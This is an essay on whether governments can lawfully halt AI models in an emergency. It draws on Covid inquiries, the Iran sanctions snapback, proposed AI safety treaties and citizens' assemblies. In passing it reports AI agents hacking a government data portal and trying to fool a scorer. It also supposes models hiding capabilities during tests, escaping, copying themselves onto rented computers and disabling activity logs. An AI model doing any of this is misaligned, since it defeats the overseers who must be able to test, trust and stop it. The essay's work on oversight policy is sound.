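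In its November 2025 report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". It estimated that if the first lockdown had begun a week earlier, on March 16, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by July 1, 2020, a reduction of 48 percent. A large effect is plausible because if infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week.

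But the estimate comes from a model of what would have happened under an earlier lockdown. The government had already advised people on March 16 to avoid unnecessary contact, and many did. The statistician Simon Wood argued in 2021 that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. If so, the order made less difference than the model implies. Some people protected by an earlier lockdown might also have caught the virus that winter instead. The inquiry itself thought that earlier, milder measures might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It is reasonable to conclude that delay led to many deaths, but much less certain that ordering the lockdown a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 of them.

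Ministers delayed because they misjudged how far the virus had spread and doubted that the public would put up with restrictions for long, not because they lacked legal power. They had the 1984 act throughout February and could have signed regulations under it in an afternoon. An emergency law removes one possible cause of delay, but a government that has passed one may wrongly feel prepared.

The inquiry also wanted Parliament to have more control over emergency powers, through time limits and regular reports on how ministers use them. An independent commission on public health emergency powers, led by another retired judge, Jack Beatson, had called in 2024 for stronger scrutiny and a clearer distinction between law and advice. Both criticized the government for acting late and then relying too heavily on rules that Parliament barely examined. Those criticisms are compatible, since the 2020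 votes took far less time than the government's decisions.

Sweden's government had weaker powers and chose mostly to give advice. In April 2020 parliament let it close places such as shopping centers if it submitted each measure to parliament immediately. The government never used this power, which expired at the end of June. Sweden's official commission concluded in 2022 that relying on voluntary measures had been broadly right, but that the government should have acted earlier and more forcefully in the spring of 2020. Inquiries in two countries with very different laws thus both found that their governments had been slow.

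An Australian government inquiry reported in 2024 that trust had fallen and that people were unlikely to accept many of the pandemic measures again. A vote taken when a measure is adopted can't reflect this later loss of trust. People who consent to an emergency measure and later decide that officials handled it badly may refuse in the next emergency, when the danger could be greater.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

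Governments had much more experience with epidemics than they have with AI systems that escape control. They had public laboratories, doctors trained to report diseases, and laws shaped by previous outbreaks. Britain had ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020. Yet Mengesha and colleagues point out that its plans did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. They use this to argue that governments should prepare capabilities that work in many crises instead of planning for the most likely one.

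In a pilot study, responding to biological scenarios required few abilities that had no substitute, so a government with a gap in its preparations had other ways to respond. Some scenarios involving loss of control of AI required more such abilities. If these rough ratings are right, even Britain's slow pandemic response in 2020 had fallbacks that a government would lack in those AI scenarios.

The spread of an AI system may also be harder to see. By late March 2020, hospitals were filling up and governments were publishing daily death counts, so the public could judge whether there was an emergency. Copies of a model could spread across rented computers without such visible signs. An AI emergency could look more like February 2020, when the danger was growing but hardly visible. Governments handled that month badly. This strengthens the case for a low-level alert like the one the WHO's committee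 requested, because officials who must choose between doing nothing and declaring a full emergency will tend to wait.

A lockdown needs the cooperation of millions of people, while an AI halt might bind one developer and a few cloud companies. That makes a halt easier to enforce and less of a burden on the average person, but it also removes a safeguard. Everyone under lockdown knew what the government was doing and had a reason to ask whether it was necessary, whereas most voters would not notice if officials suspended one company's model for a bad reason. A halt that cut off electricity would be more like a lockdown in this respect.

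Private companies hold much of the evidence about AI. Laboratories outside China could build their own tests for the new virus after Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence in January 2020, but nobody outside OpenAI could have checked its account of the July break-in until it let investigators read the transcripts. The health regulations suggest a partial remedy, because they let the WHO start from unofficial reports instead of waiting for the affected country to notify it. An AI regulator should likewise be able to start from a victim's report, such as Hugging Face's disclosure in July.

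An AI halt is easier to undo than a lockdown. Most users of a suspended model can start using it again, but nobody could give children back the months of school they missed or let families hold the funerals they had to skip. By the reasoning about mistaken halts, officials should therefore tolerate more false alarms with AI than with lockdowns. But lifting an AI halt too soon could be harder to correct. When governments relaxed pandemic restrictions too soon, infections usually rose over several weeks, which gave them time to change course. A model that escapes after officials release it could copy itself widely in an afternoon.

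The comparison between pandemics and AI is weakest where someone is trying to defeat the emergency measure. Viruses evolve, but they cannot read regulations or plan around them, so English ministers could openly explain how they decided which towns faced tighter restrictions. An AI system might hide its capabilities during a test, as the July agents tried to fool a scorer, and a hostile government or criminal group might help it spread. An AI law should still state publicly what permits a halt, but officials would have to keep the details of their tests secret.

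## Can states agree in advance on joint emergency measures?

A national law cannot halt a model running in another country. If an American model copied itself onto rented computers in Singapore and Brazil, even a well-written law that Congress passed within a day would not stop those copies. The governments involved would have to improvise unless they had already signed a conditional treaty, which sets out what each would do once a stated condition was met.

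NATO members have used their mutual-defense clause once. On September 12, 2001, they agreed that it would cover the previous day's attacks if those attacks had been directed from abroad. The United States then presented its evidence, and on October 2 the members accepted that the condition was met. This obliged each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary".

An AI treaty would likewise need a triggering condition, somebody to certify that it has been met, and duties that begin on certification. It would also need verification, because a government can hide a training run much more easily than it can pretend to have sent troops. The treaty should at least suspend the right to withdraw during a halt, because it would achieve little if a state could leave just as its duties began. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that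 extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Why states sign, and why they argue later

Accepting a duty has a lower expected cost when the duty is unlikely to take effect. Suppose a government expects a joint halt to cost its economy $100 billion and sees a 5 percent chance that the condition for the halt will ever be met. Signing has an expected cost of $5 billion. If the chance later rises to 90 percent, the expected cost of the same treaty rises to $90 billion.

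Governments that sign early also don't know whose model will cause an emergency, so each has a reason to want fair rules. They don't have to agree about the danger. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, comparing the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". A government that agreed with him could sign and expect to pay for little more than inspections.

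This changes as the condition gets closer, because by then one government usually knows that its own company would have to stop. Its officials have a strong reason to argue that the condition has not been met, or that the other side broke the treaty first. Iran, Russia and China made the second kind of argument in 2025, when three European governments used an automatic rule to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran.

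### How the sanctions on Iran came back

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated. But an ordinary Security Council resolution to do so would have needed nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked it.

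Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, got around this with a mechanism called snapback. Any state still taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". Unless the Council then adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions relief, the old sanctions returned. A veto could therefore only help to bring the sanctions back.

Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on August 28, 2025, less than two months before their right to do so expired, according to Security Council Report (2025). On September 19 the Council voted on whether to keep Iran's sanctions relief. Mishra (2025) reports that Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favor, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a delay and lost by the same margin, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort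 to Extend Iran Sanctions ‘Snapback’ Deadline* (2025). The UN Secretariat says the sanctions applied again from September 27.

On September 19, the sanctions relief got only four of the nine votes it required, so nobody needed a veto to block it. The way the resolution framed the vote still decided the outcome. If the Council had voted on restoring the sanctions instead, the nine members who opposed the relief could have supplied the nine votes needed, but Russia or China could have vetoed the result.

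### The clock worked and the dispute continued

Russia and China did not accept the outcome. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025), they and Iran argued that the three European states had no standing to start the 30-day period, because they had stopped keeping their own commitments and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. They declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council had finished with the matter.

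In 2020, the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal. The Council took no formal decision, but 13 of its 15 members objected and its president declined to act. Iran's UN mission cited this as a precedent, claiming that the Council had confirmed Washington's lack of standing. The objection about standing was weaker in 2025, because the three European states had never left the deal. It still had some substance, since they had kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift in 2023.

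The argument was still going on in June 2026, when Russia forced a vote on whether the Security Council could even meet on the subject and lost 11 to 2, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The committee that oversees the sanctions was not working normally, and the American representative complained that two members were blocking its regular report. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports that European governments had said they would comply with the restored sanctions, while Russia and China had said they would keep trading with Iran.

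An automatic rule can therefore decide what happens if a council cannot agree, and this one took effect on schedule. But it left open who was entitled to use it, and it could not make two powerful states enforce measures they considered void. It may also have reduced inspectors' access, because Iran responded by moving to suspend its latest agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

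One major power's refusal to take part would damage an AI halt more than it would damage sanctions. Sanctions can hurt Iran even if Russia ignores them, because European banks and shipping companies obey. If China ignored a joint halt on training, American developers would soon question why they should keep observing it.

### A treaty that pauses dangerous models

The AI proposal closest to a conditional treaty is in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Government AI safety institutes would set a threshold for training compute, and any model above it would have to be tested during development. The institutes would get access to the model's inner workings, while accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, each state would have to ensure that its development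 paused. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used, and inspectors could visit data centers.

Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes set the compute level. The earlier international proposals they review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a 10,000-fold difference, and FRONTIER would start at 10<sup>26</sup>. The disagreement is less serious than it looks because the level only determines which models get tested, and it is much harder to decide which of those to pause.

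The paper says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the model does. If an institute could not tell, it would not be convinced, yet no pause would be required. This would probably happen often, since the paper acknowledges that current tests cannot certify a model as safe.

The Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit where two of the three authors work, had suggested a stricter rule. A developer would have to show that its model's risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year (one in 50,000), which is the accepted level for nuclear reactors according to the proposal. Engineers can estimate such risks for reactors from long records of how pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI systems trying to escape. If regulators applied the rule literally, they would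 have to stop nearly every model above the compute level immediately, so the treaty would be almost unconditional in practice.

The institutes chosen as certifiers may also lack independence. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine closely only the models developed in its own country, so under the paper's proposal, institutes would accept one another's results. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, so a commerce secretary could influence a finding that stopped an American company, and China would have to trust that finding. The paper's list of provisions includes no procedure for disagreements between institutes.

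### The case for halting before any trigger

A reader of the Observatory's proposal objected that it meant racing "to the brink" and hoping to stop there. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develop that objection into a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their halt would begin when the agreement took effect, with no trigger, and would last until researchers had a track record of solving safety problems over several years and other conditions were met.

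Scher and colleagues oppose waiting partly because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments must also control who runs it, which would take more invasive measures than preventing its training. Waiting also lets more chips spread around the world and gives governments more time to build secret facilities. These are good arguments against a late trigger, but they are less persuasive to a government that doubts the danger. It could sign a conditional treaty, whereas this one would impose restrictions immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose starting with transparency measures.

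Their draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of FRONTIER's level. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Some models already public in 2025 had exceeded the proposed limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that many operations to train. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

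Better training methods would gradually make these limits ineffective. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and a developer could then get it without approval. The draft therefore also restricts research on such methods, and governments would check compliance through interviews, informants and intelligence work. Many people who would accept a 30-day suspension of one model would reject limits on research, and the paper concedes that such limits are normally a bad idea.

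| | Iran snapback | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 30 days after a complaint, unless the Council votes to keep the relief | When institutes find an unacceptable risk | When the agreement takes effect |
| Who decides | Any state taking part in the deal | National AI safety institutes | The states that join, led by the US and China |
| Main duty | Apply UN sanctions | Pause the model's development | Stop large training runs and some research |
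| Enforcement | Each state | Each state | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

Even a willing government would need much preparation to carry out either AI plan. In their work on an "Off Switch", Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, including what computing governments would have to monitor after a halt and what a suitable emergency response plan would contain.

One earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), proposes a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and includes an article on emergency response plans. Member states would review the compute limit at least once a year, which may not be often enough. Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers who would revise such limits every couple of months.

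### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have promised much less. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on September 25, 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping. The dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which match closely except that China's uses the term "AI" for the subject.

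Neither version defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models caused a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, by November 17, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

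Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, in what seems to have been the exchange they had promised. China's account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement is useful, but it does not commit either country to stop or disconnect anything. The leaders are expected to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

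A channel could still prevent a serious mistake. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could matter a great deal. But a channel only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel would also have been useless for the first nine days of the July incident, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents.

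States have previously accepted a firmer duty to warn. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a convention that requires a country to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A similar AI convention would be easier to negotiate than a halt, since giving a warning demands little of a country and a false alarm can be withdrawn.

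Other official texts mostly leave the response to individual states or companies. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, requires its members to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but does not require them to act together. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. This promise is also conditional, but each company decides whether it has kept the risks below its limits.

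### Who has agreed to a treaty body's decisions?

A treaty carries more consent if a legislature has approved it. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and presidents often avoid seeking it. The Obama administration treated the Iran deal as a political commitment, and Congress gave itself only a chance to disapprove of it. In September 2015, senators voted 58 to 42 to move ahead with disapproval, two votes short of overcoming a filibuster. The deal went forward with the backing of 42 senators, when a treaty would have needed 67. President Trump withdrew from it less than three years later without asking Congress.

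Approval of the original text also does not obviously cover what a treaty body decides afterwards. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let safety institutes lower its compute threshold. MIRI's draft would put a US–China Executive Council in charge and let it expand. Frequent changes may be unavoidable because the technology moves so fast, but a senator who votes for a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations has not approved a later reduction to 10<sup>22</sup>.

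The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its members decide on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington held that one of these later decisions was not law that an American court could enforce. It warned that treating the decision as law would raise the question of whether Congress had delegated its power to an international body. A company could make the same argument against a halt ordered by an AI council. Congress could help by approving a list of measures in advance and requiring a new vote for anything beyond it. The World Health Organization's rules count a government's silence as consent, which would be a poor way to approve a halt.

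Under the general law of treaties, states that stay outside a treaty have no duties under it. Yet MIRI's draft would deny them advanced chips, and its members could disrupt a project that they considered dangerous. These measures are understandable, because a single AI escaping control anywhere could harm everyone. But a country could lose its computing industry under rules written by two larger countries, one of which also makes the best chips. The coalition could reduce this unfairness by giving smaller states seats on the council and continued access to safe models. If it used force without the Security Council's authorization, it would face the same legal objection that NATO faced over Kosovo.

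### How much should be automatic?

Unlike national measures, automatic duties can make two governments pause their developers together, so neither gains on the other. They also remove the temptation to wait for the other side to move first. Their main disadvantage is that a false alarm would stop work in several countries, and a government could raise one on purpose to hold back a rival.

The size of that problem depends on who can start the halt. Suppose the United States and China judge independently, and each would recognize a real danger 90 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in 20 percent of cases where there is no danger. If either could act alone, they would catch 99 percent of real dangers but halt needlessly in 36 percent of the cases without danger. If both had to agree, they would catch 81 percent and halt needlessly in 4 percent. Two rival governments are more likely to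 judge independently than two members of one cabinet, but rivals may also misreport what they believe.

One compromise is to let either government start a short pause, perhaps 14 days, that also stops its own developers, and to require both governments to approve any extension. Britain, France and Germany risked relatively little economically when they restored the sanctions on Iran, but a government that had to halt its own companies would think harder before starting a pause. The pause would still lapse if the accused state refused to extend it, even if the danger was real, so it would mainly give inspectors time to investigate.

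A joint pause in training would not stop a model that had already escaped. To contain one, states could promise to have cloud companies on their territory remove any copy the developer identified. Governments would have less reason to dispute this duty, since few would want someone else's escaped model on their computers. But they would need the legal power to enforce the removal, which the American government does not clearly have yet.

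## Can the public decide the conditions beforehand?

In all these arrangements, legislatures and governments give the consent. Ordinary people could also help decide in advance when officials may halt an AI model. They would answer questions on which engineers and lawyers have no special authority, rather than draft the law or judge whether a particular model had escaped.

One of these is which dangers justify a halt. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to disable a hospital network, but not whether people would rather accept that risk or lose the model for a month. Another is how many false alarms are acceptable. In the earlier example of a 30-day suspension, an official who acted at the lowest level of risk that justified an order would make about 25 mistaken orders for every correct one. People who lost service 25 times by mistake might reject that ratio, or accept it only with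 compensation. The public could also say whom it would trust to give the order, and which orders a court or inquiry must always review.

A practical reason to ask the public early is that nobody can hold in-depth deliberations during a health crisis, as Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2017) point out in *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources*. They also warn that public opinion varies between groups and over time, so it cannot by itself determine what officials ought to do.

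### Four ways to ask the public

| Method | Who takes part | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample, often 1,000 to 2,000 people | Answer questions, usually without preparation | Percentages |
| Election | Everyone who votes | Choose between candidates | Representatives who can make law |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often several hundred | Answer questions, study and discuss the subject, then answer again | Percentages before and after |
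| Citizens' assembly | A random sample, often about 100 | Hear witnesses over several weekends and draft proposals | Recommendations, with votes |

An ordinary poll measures what people think now, even if they have never considered the question. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to estimate what people would think if they had time and good information. Members of a citizens' assembly also have to agree on a text, which makes them face trade-offs that a person answering a poll can ignore. An election is the only one of the four methods that gives anyone the power to make law.

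### What the polls on stopping AI measure

About 8 in 10 Americans think it is "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half say the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But 67 percent disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI, so some of those who want human control may not want his cabinet secretaries to exercise it.

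In September, two polling firms asked about pausing AI development and got different answers. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator set rules and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 percent wanted a pause to reduce the risks, 31 percent wanted development to continue, and 22 percent did not know.

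Some of that 20-point gap may come from asking likely voters instead of all adults. The wording probably mattered too, because the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill came with a new regulator and a condition for ending it. A legislator could quote whichever figure supports their argument.

Neither figure measures support for an emergency power. A person could favor pausing a whole industry but oppose suspending one model for a few weeks, or the reverse. A poll on FRONTIER's provisional orders would have to ask something like: "Should the commerce secretary be able to suspend an AI model for up to 45 days, normally without court review, on a preliminary finding that it could soon kill more than 50 people?" Many people would want to know more before answering.

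### Did the midterms give Congress a mandate?

After the Democrats' large victory in November, Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. They cite an NBC exit poll in which a majority said AI and data centers had mattered a lot to their vote. Wiblin, who wants much stronger regulation, thinks AI was not among the top three issues but was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. Both claims can be true, since a voter can weigh several issues heavily.

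The exit poll combined AI with data centers, which people may oppose because of their electricity bills or nearby noise. A vote against a data center is therefore not evidence of what the voter thinks about escaped models.

An election can support a specific measure if the candidates disagreed about it and voters knew where they stood. That was hardly possible here. The Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER each have sponsors from both parties, so a voter who wanted a kill switch could not get one just by choosing a party. The AP-NORC poll, published less than a month before the election, also found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

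The winners have not decided how Congress will handle AI either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction. On December 1, Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. The election gives Congress a good reason to hold hearings and pass legislation, but it cannot settle whether a suspension should last 14 days or 45, or who should order it.

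### How Marylanders debated ventilators

The closest precedent for asking the public about emergency conditions comes from medicine. In a severe flu pandemic, hospitals might have too few ventilators. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Daugherty Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes 15 half-day forums in Maryland between May 2012 and May 2014, in which 324 people discussed who should get one. The organizers feared that laypeople would defer to professionals, so they held eight forums for the general public and seven separate ones for health and disaster workers.

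Participants received a background document in advance. They then met in groups of five to nine, with a trained facilitator, to discuss six possible principles, such as saving those most likely to survive or drawing lots. They also questioned a panel of experts, whom the organizers had told to give facts, not opinions. Everyone filled in a survey before and after.

By the end, 71 percent thought hospitals should often or always favor patients likely to survive the current illness, and 56 percent said the same of those likely to live longest afterwards. Only 4 percent thought hospitals should often or always use a lottery. The hardest question was whether doctors could take a ventilator from a patient who needed it and give it to another. In the final survey, 63 percent said yes, 22 percent said no and the rest were unsure. About half of those who answered both surveys had changed their minds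 on this.

Many participants found it harder to accept taking a ventilator away than not providing one. The public might feel the same about AI and object more to switching off a model that hospitals already use than to blocking the release of an equally dangerous new one. A legislature would need to know about that difference, which an engineer's estimate of the danger would not include.

The forums had weaknesses. The organizers recruited through advertisements and local networks instead of by lot, and 63 percent of the lay participants who reported their education had a college degree. Views differed by race. After accounting for age, sex and location, the odds that Black participants wanted hospitals to rely often on saving the most years of life were about a third of the odds for white participants. A forum with few Black members could have missed that disagreement.

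### What officials did with the answers

The plan based on the forums appeared in August 2017, more than three years after the last forum. It would take effect only if the governor declared a catastrophic health emergency and then ordered hospitals to start rationing. The governor declared the emergency on March 5, 2020. By June he had not ordered rationing, according to Ropes & Gray's *Key Considerations for COVID-19 Emergency Triage Policies in Maryland* (2020).

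*Getting Real* (Elson, Gwon and colleagues, 2021) reports that Maryland had taken no action on the 2017 plan before the pandemic. In March 2020 a group of large hospital systems began turning it into working instructions. The group eventually included five systems, which together had about half of the state's hospitals, and sent drafts to the governor's office. The governor neither endorsed the instructions nor gave them to other hospitals, and decided to wait until the situation required them. A chaplain at a small hospital on the Eastern Shore had to search for guidance on what her hospital should do if it ran out of equipment.

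So the public's advice influenced hospitals, but the state never gave it legal force. With an order from the governor, doctors who followed the plan would have been protected from lawsuits and prosecution. An engineer who disconnected a model on the advice of a citizens' assembly would face the same legal risk if no statute backed the advice.

The planners also left out part of what the public wanted. Almost half of the participants thought hospitals should often or always favor people of particular value to others in a pandemic, such as medical workers. The planners dropped this principle because most medical ethicists opposed it, though they kept some priority for pregnant women. That may have been the right decision, but officials who ask for the public's advice and then reject it should explain why.

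Other states had similar gaps. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) examined 31 state plans for rationing care. Of these, 21 had continuing engagement with the community and health providers, but only 16 had clear triggers and lines of responsibility. Public consultation is of little use if nobody knows when the plan starts or who is in charge.

### Deliberation on quarantine and lockdown

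In 2008, researchers in Adelaide, Australia, asked 12 citizens when quarantine and limits on social contact would be acceptable in a flu pandemic. *Including the public in pandemic planning* (Braunack-Mayer, Street and colleagues, 2010) reports that the group considered six situations and agreed on only one. They thought a traveler who might have caught the virus should stay home if she had enough support there. They disagreed about whether a quarantined widower could attend his wife's funeral, and whether the government should close schools five weeks before final exams.

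Yet they were generally willing to punish people who broke quarantine, as long as those people had received reasonable financial and practical help. Members of an AI assembly might likewise accept a strict shutdown power if those harmed by a shutdown got help, such as a backup system and some money for a clinic that lost its scheduling system.

The Netherlands ran a much larger exercise during the pandemic itself. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) reports that 30,000 people advised the government online on which of eight lockdown rules to relax between May 20 and July 20, 2020. Participants saw the likely effects of each choice, including the strain on hospitals. They wanted some rules relaxed, but not so many that the health system would be seriously overloaded, and they disliked exemptions for particular groups because these would divide people.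 The researchers calculated from these choices that participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 among older people.

Officials otherwise make this kind of trade-off for the public without saying so. But the exercise was an exception. Mouter and colleagues describe public participation in pandemic decisions as "notably absent", and another Dutch study, *Preferences for public engagement in decision-making regarding four COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions*, notes that researchers had collected public views more often than governments had incorporated them into decisions.

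### An assembly whose advice became law

Ireland's experience was better. Its constitution had banned nearly all abortions since 1983, and politicians were reluctant to reopen the subject. In 2016 parliament set up a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people, chaired by a judge. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the ban. In April 2017, 64 percent of the members who voted on the question recommended allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban in a referendum by 66 to 34 percent. Parliament legalized abortion up to 12 weeks that December.

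The assembly had no power to change the law, and the authority for the change came from the referendum and parliament. The assembly gave politicians a worked-out proposal and some evidence that ordinary people would support it after hearing both sides. The United States has no national referendum, so Congress would have to supply all the legal authority for an AI law. Governments can also ignore an assembly. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government later rejected or weakened many of them.

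Several organizations have held public deliberations on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs Global Dialogues, in which people in dozens of countries discuss their hopes and fears about AI and how much they trust it. In 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with technology companies on a forum about AI agents. Participants in these efforts have mainly discussed how AI should behave and where they want to use it. Their views on how polite or cautious a chatbot should be don't amount to consent to a shutdown order, though other forums in 2025 or 2026 may have covered emergency powers.

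### Objections to deciding early

In a crisis, people may not stand by decisions they made calmly. Maryland's participants changed their minds within half a day. *Priority setting of ICU resources in an influenza pandemic* reports that a participant in Canadian town halls started out clear but ended up "completely confused" and questioned her earlier decisions. But judgments made under pressure are often worse, which is the case for precommitment. Wiblin expects that after a severe AI incident, the public may be so angry that it sees interfering with AI companies as desirable in itself. Congress could compare that mood with a record of what people accepted beforehand. That record should not bind Congress, because an incident can also teach people something they could not have known.

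Small groups also have no authority to bind everyone else, and they can easily leave someone out. Suppose 5 percent of the population depends on an AI model for medical care. A random group of 12 has a 54 percent chance of including none of them, while a group of 120 has only a 0.2 percent chance. Even with 120 members, the margin of error on a close vote is about nine percentage points, so a 55 to 45 result is weak evidence of what the whole country would choose. Where the members live also matters. *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* used the Maryland method in another part of the United States because the first forums had shown that local history affected how people thought about scarcity. An assembly should therefore advise Congress, which voters can hold responsible at the next election.

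The organizers' influence is harder to remove. In Maryland they chose the two questions and the six principles, and a member of the project team sat on every expert panel. If an AI company paid for an assembly, it could get a favorable answer by leaving out the option of a long suspension. Supporters and opponents of shutdown powers should both approve the briefing materials, and members should be able to call their own witnesses and add options.

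Finally, knowledge goes out of date. New York issued draft rules for rationing ventilators in 2007 and updated them in 2015 to reflect public values and new clinical evidence (Han and Koch, 2020, *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*). Eight years between updates would be far too long for AI. Asking people about harms and measures instead of particular models would help, because what it is like to lose electricity changes more slowly than AI does. But people's dependence on AI will change, so their answers still need an end date.

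Revision can also correct what the first group missed. Maryland's 2017 plan used age to break ties between patients, and civil rights advocates objected. The Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network revised the plan with groups representing older and disabled people, and *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2021) uses a lottery to break ties instead. Hardly any forum participants had wanted hospitals to rely on lotteries, so revision can also move a plan far from what the public first said.

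### A brief for an AI assembly

Early in 2027, Congress could commission an assembly of 120 people, chosen by lot to match the country by age, region, race, education and party. They would meet for five weekends over about four months, and would be paid and have their childcare and travel costs covered. The forums in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* were much shorter, with 22 Londoners meeting for four two-hour workshops over three weeks between waves of the pandemic. But an AI assembly would have several questions to consider, rather than one main question.

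Like the Adelaide group, its members could work through specific situations:

| Situation | Possible measure | What members would decide |
|---|---|---|
| A model has switched off its activity log but harmed nobody | 72-hour suspension | Whether one official may order it, and how many mistaken orders they would accept to stop one real escape |
| A model has copied itself onto rented computers | Disconnecting those computers | What notice and compensation other customers should get |
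| A model that hospitals use may help people make a weapon | 30-day suspension | Whether hospitals get an exception, and who must review the order |
| Only a blackout would stop an escaped model | Cutting off a region's electricity | Whether to allow it at all, and whether Congress must vote first |

Members should make their choices before hearing how others voted, and then discuss the differences. A larger online exercise like the Dutch one could put the same choices to tens of thousands of people. If the two groups disagreed sharply, the assembly would have to consider whether its members had learned something important or were unrepresentative of the public.

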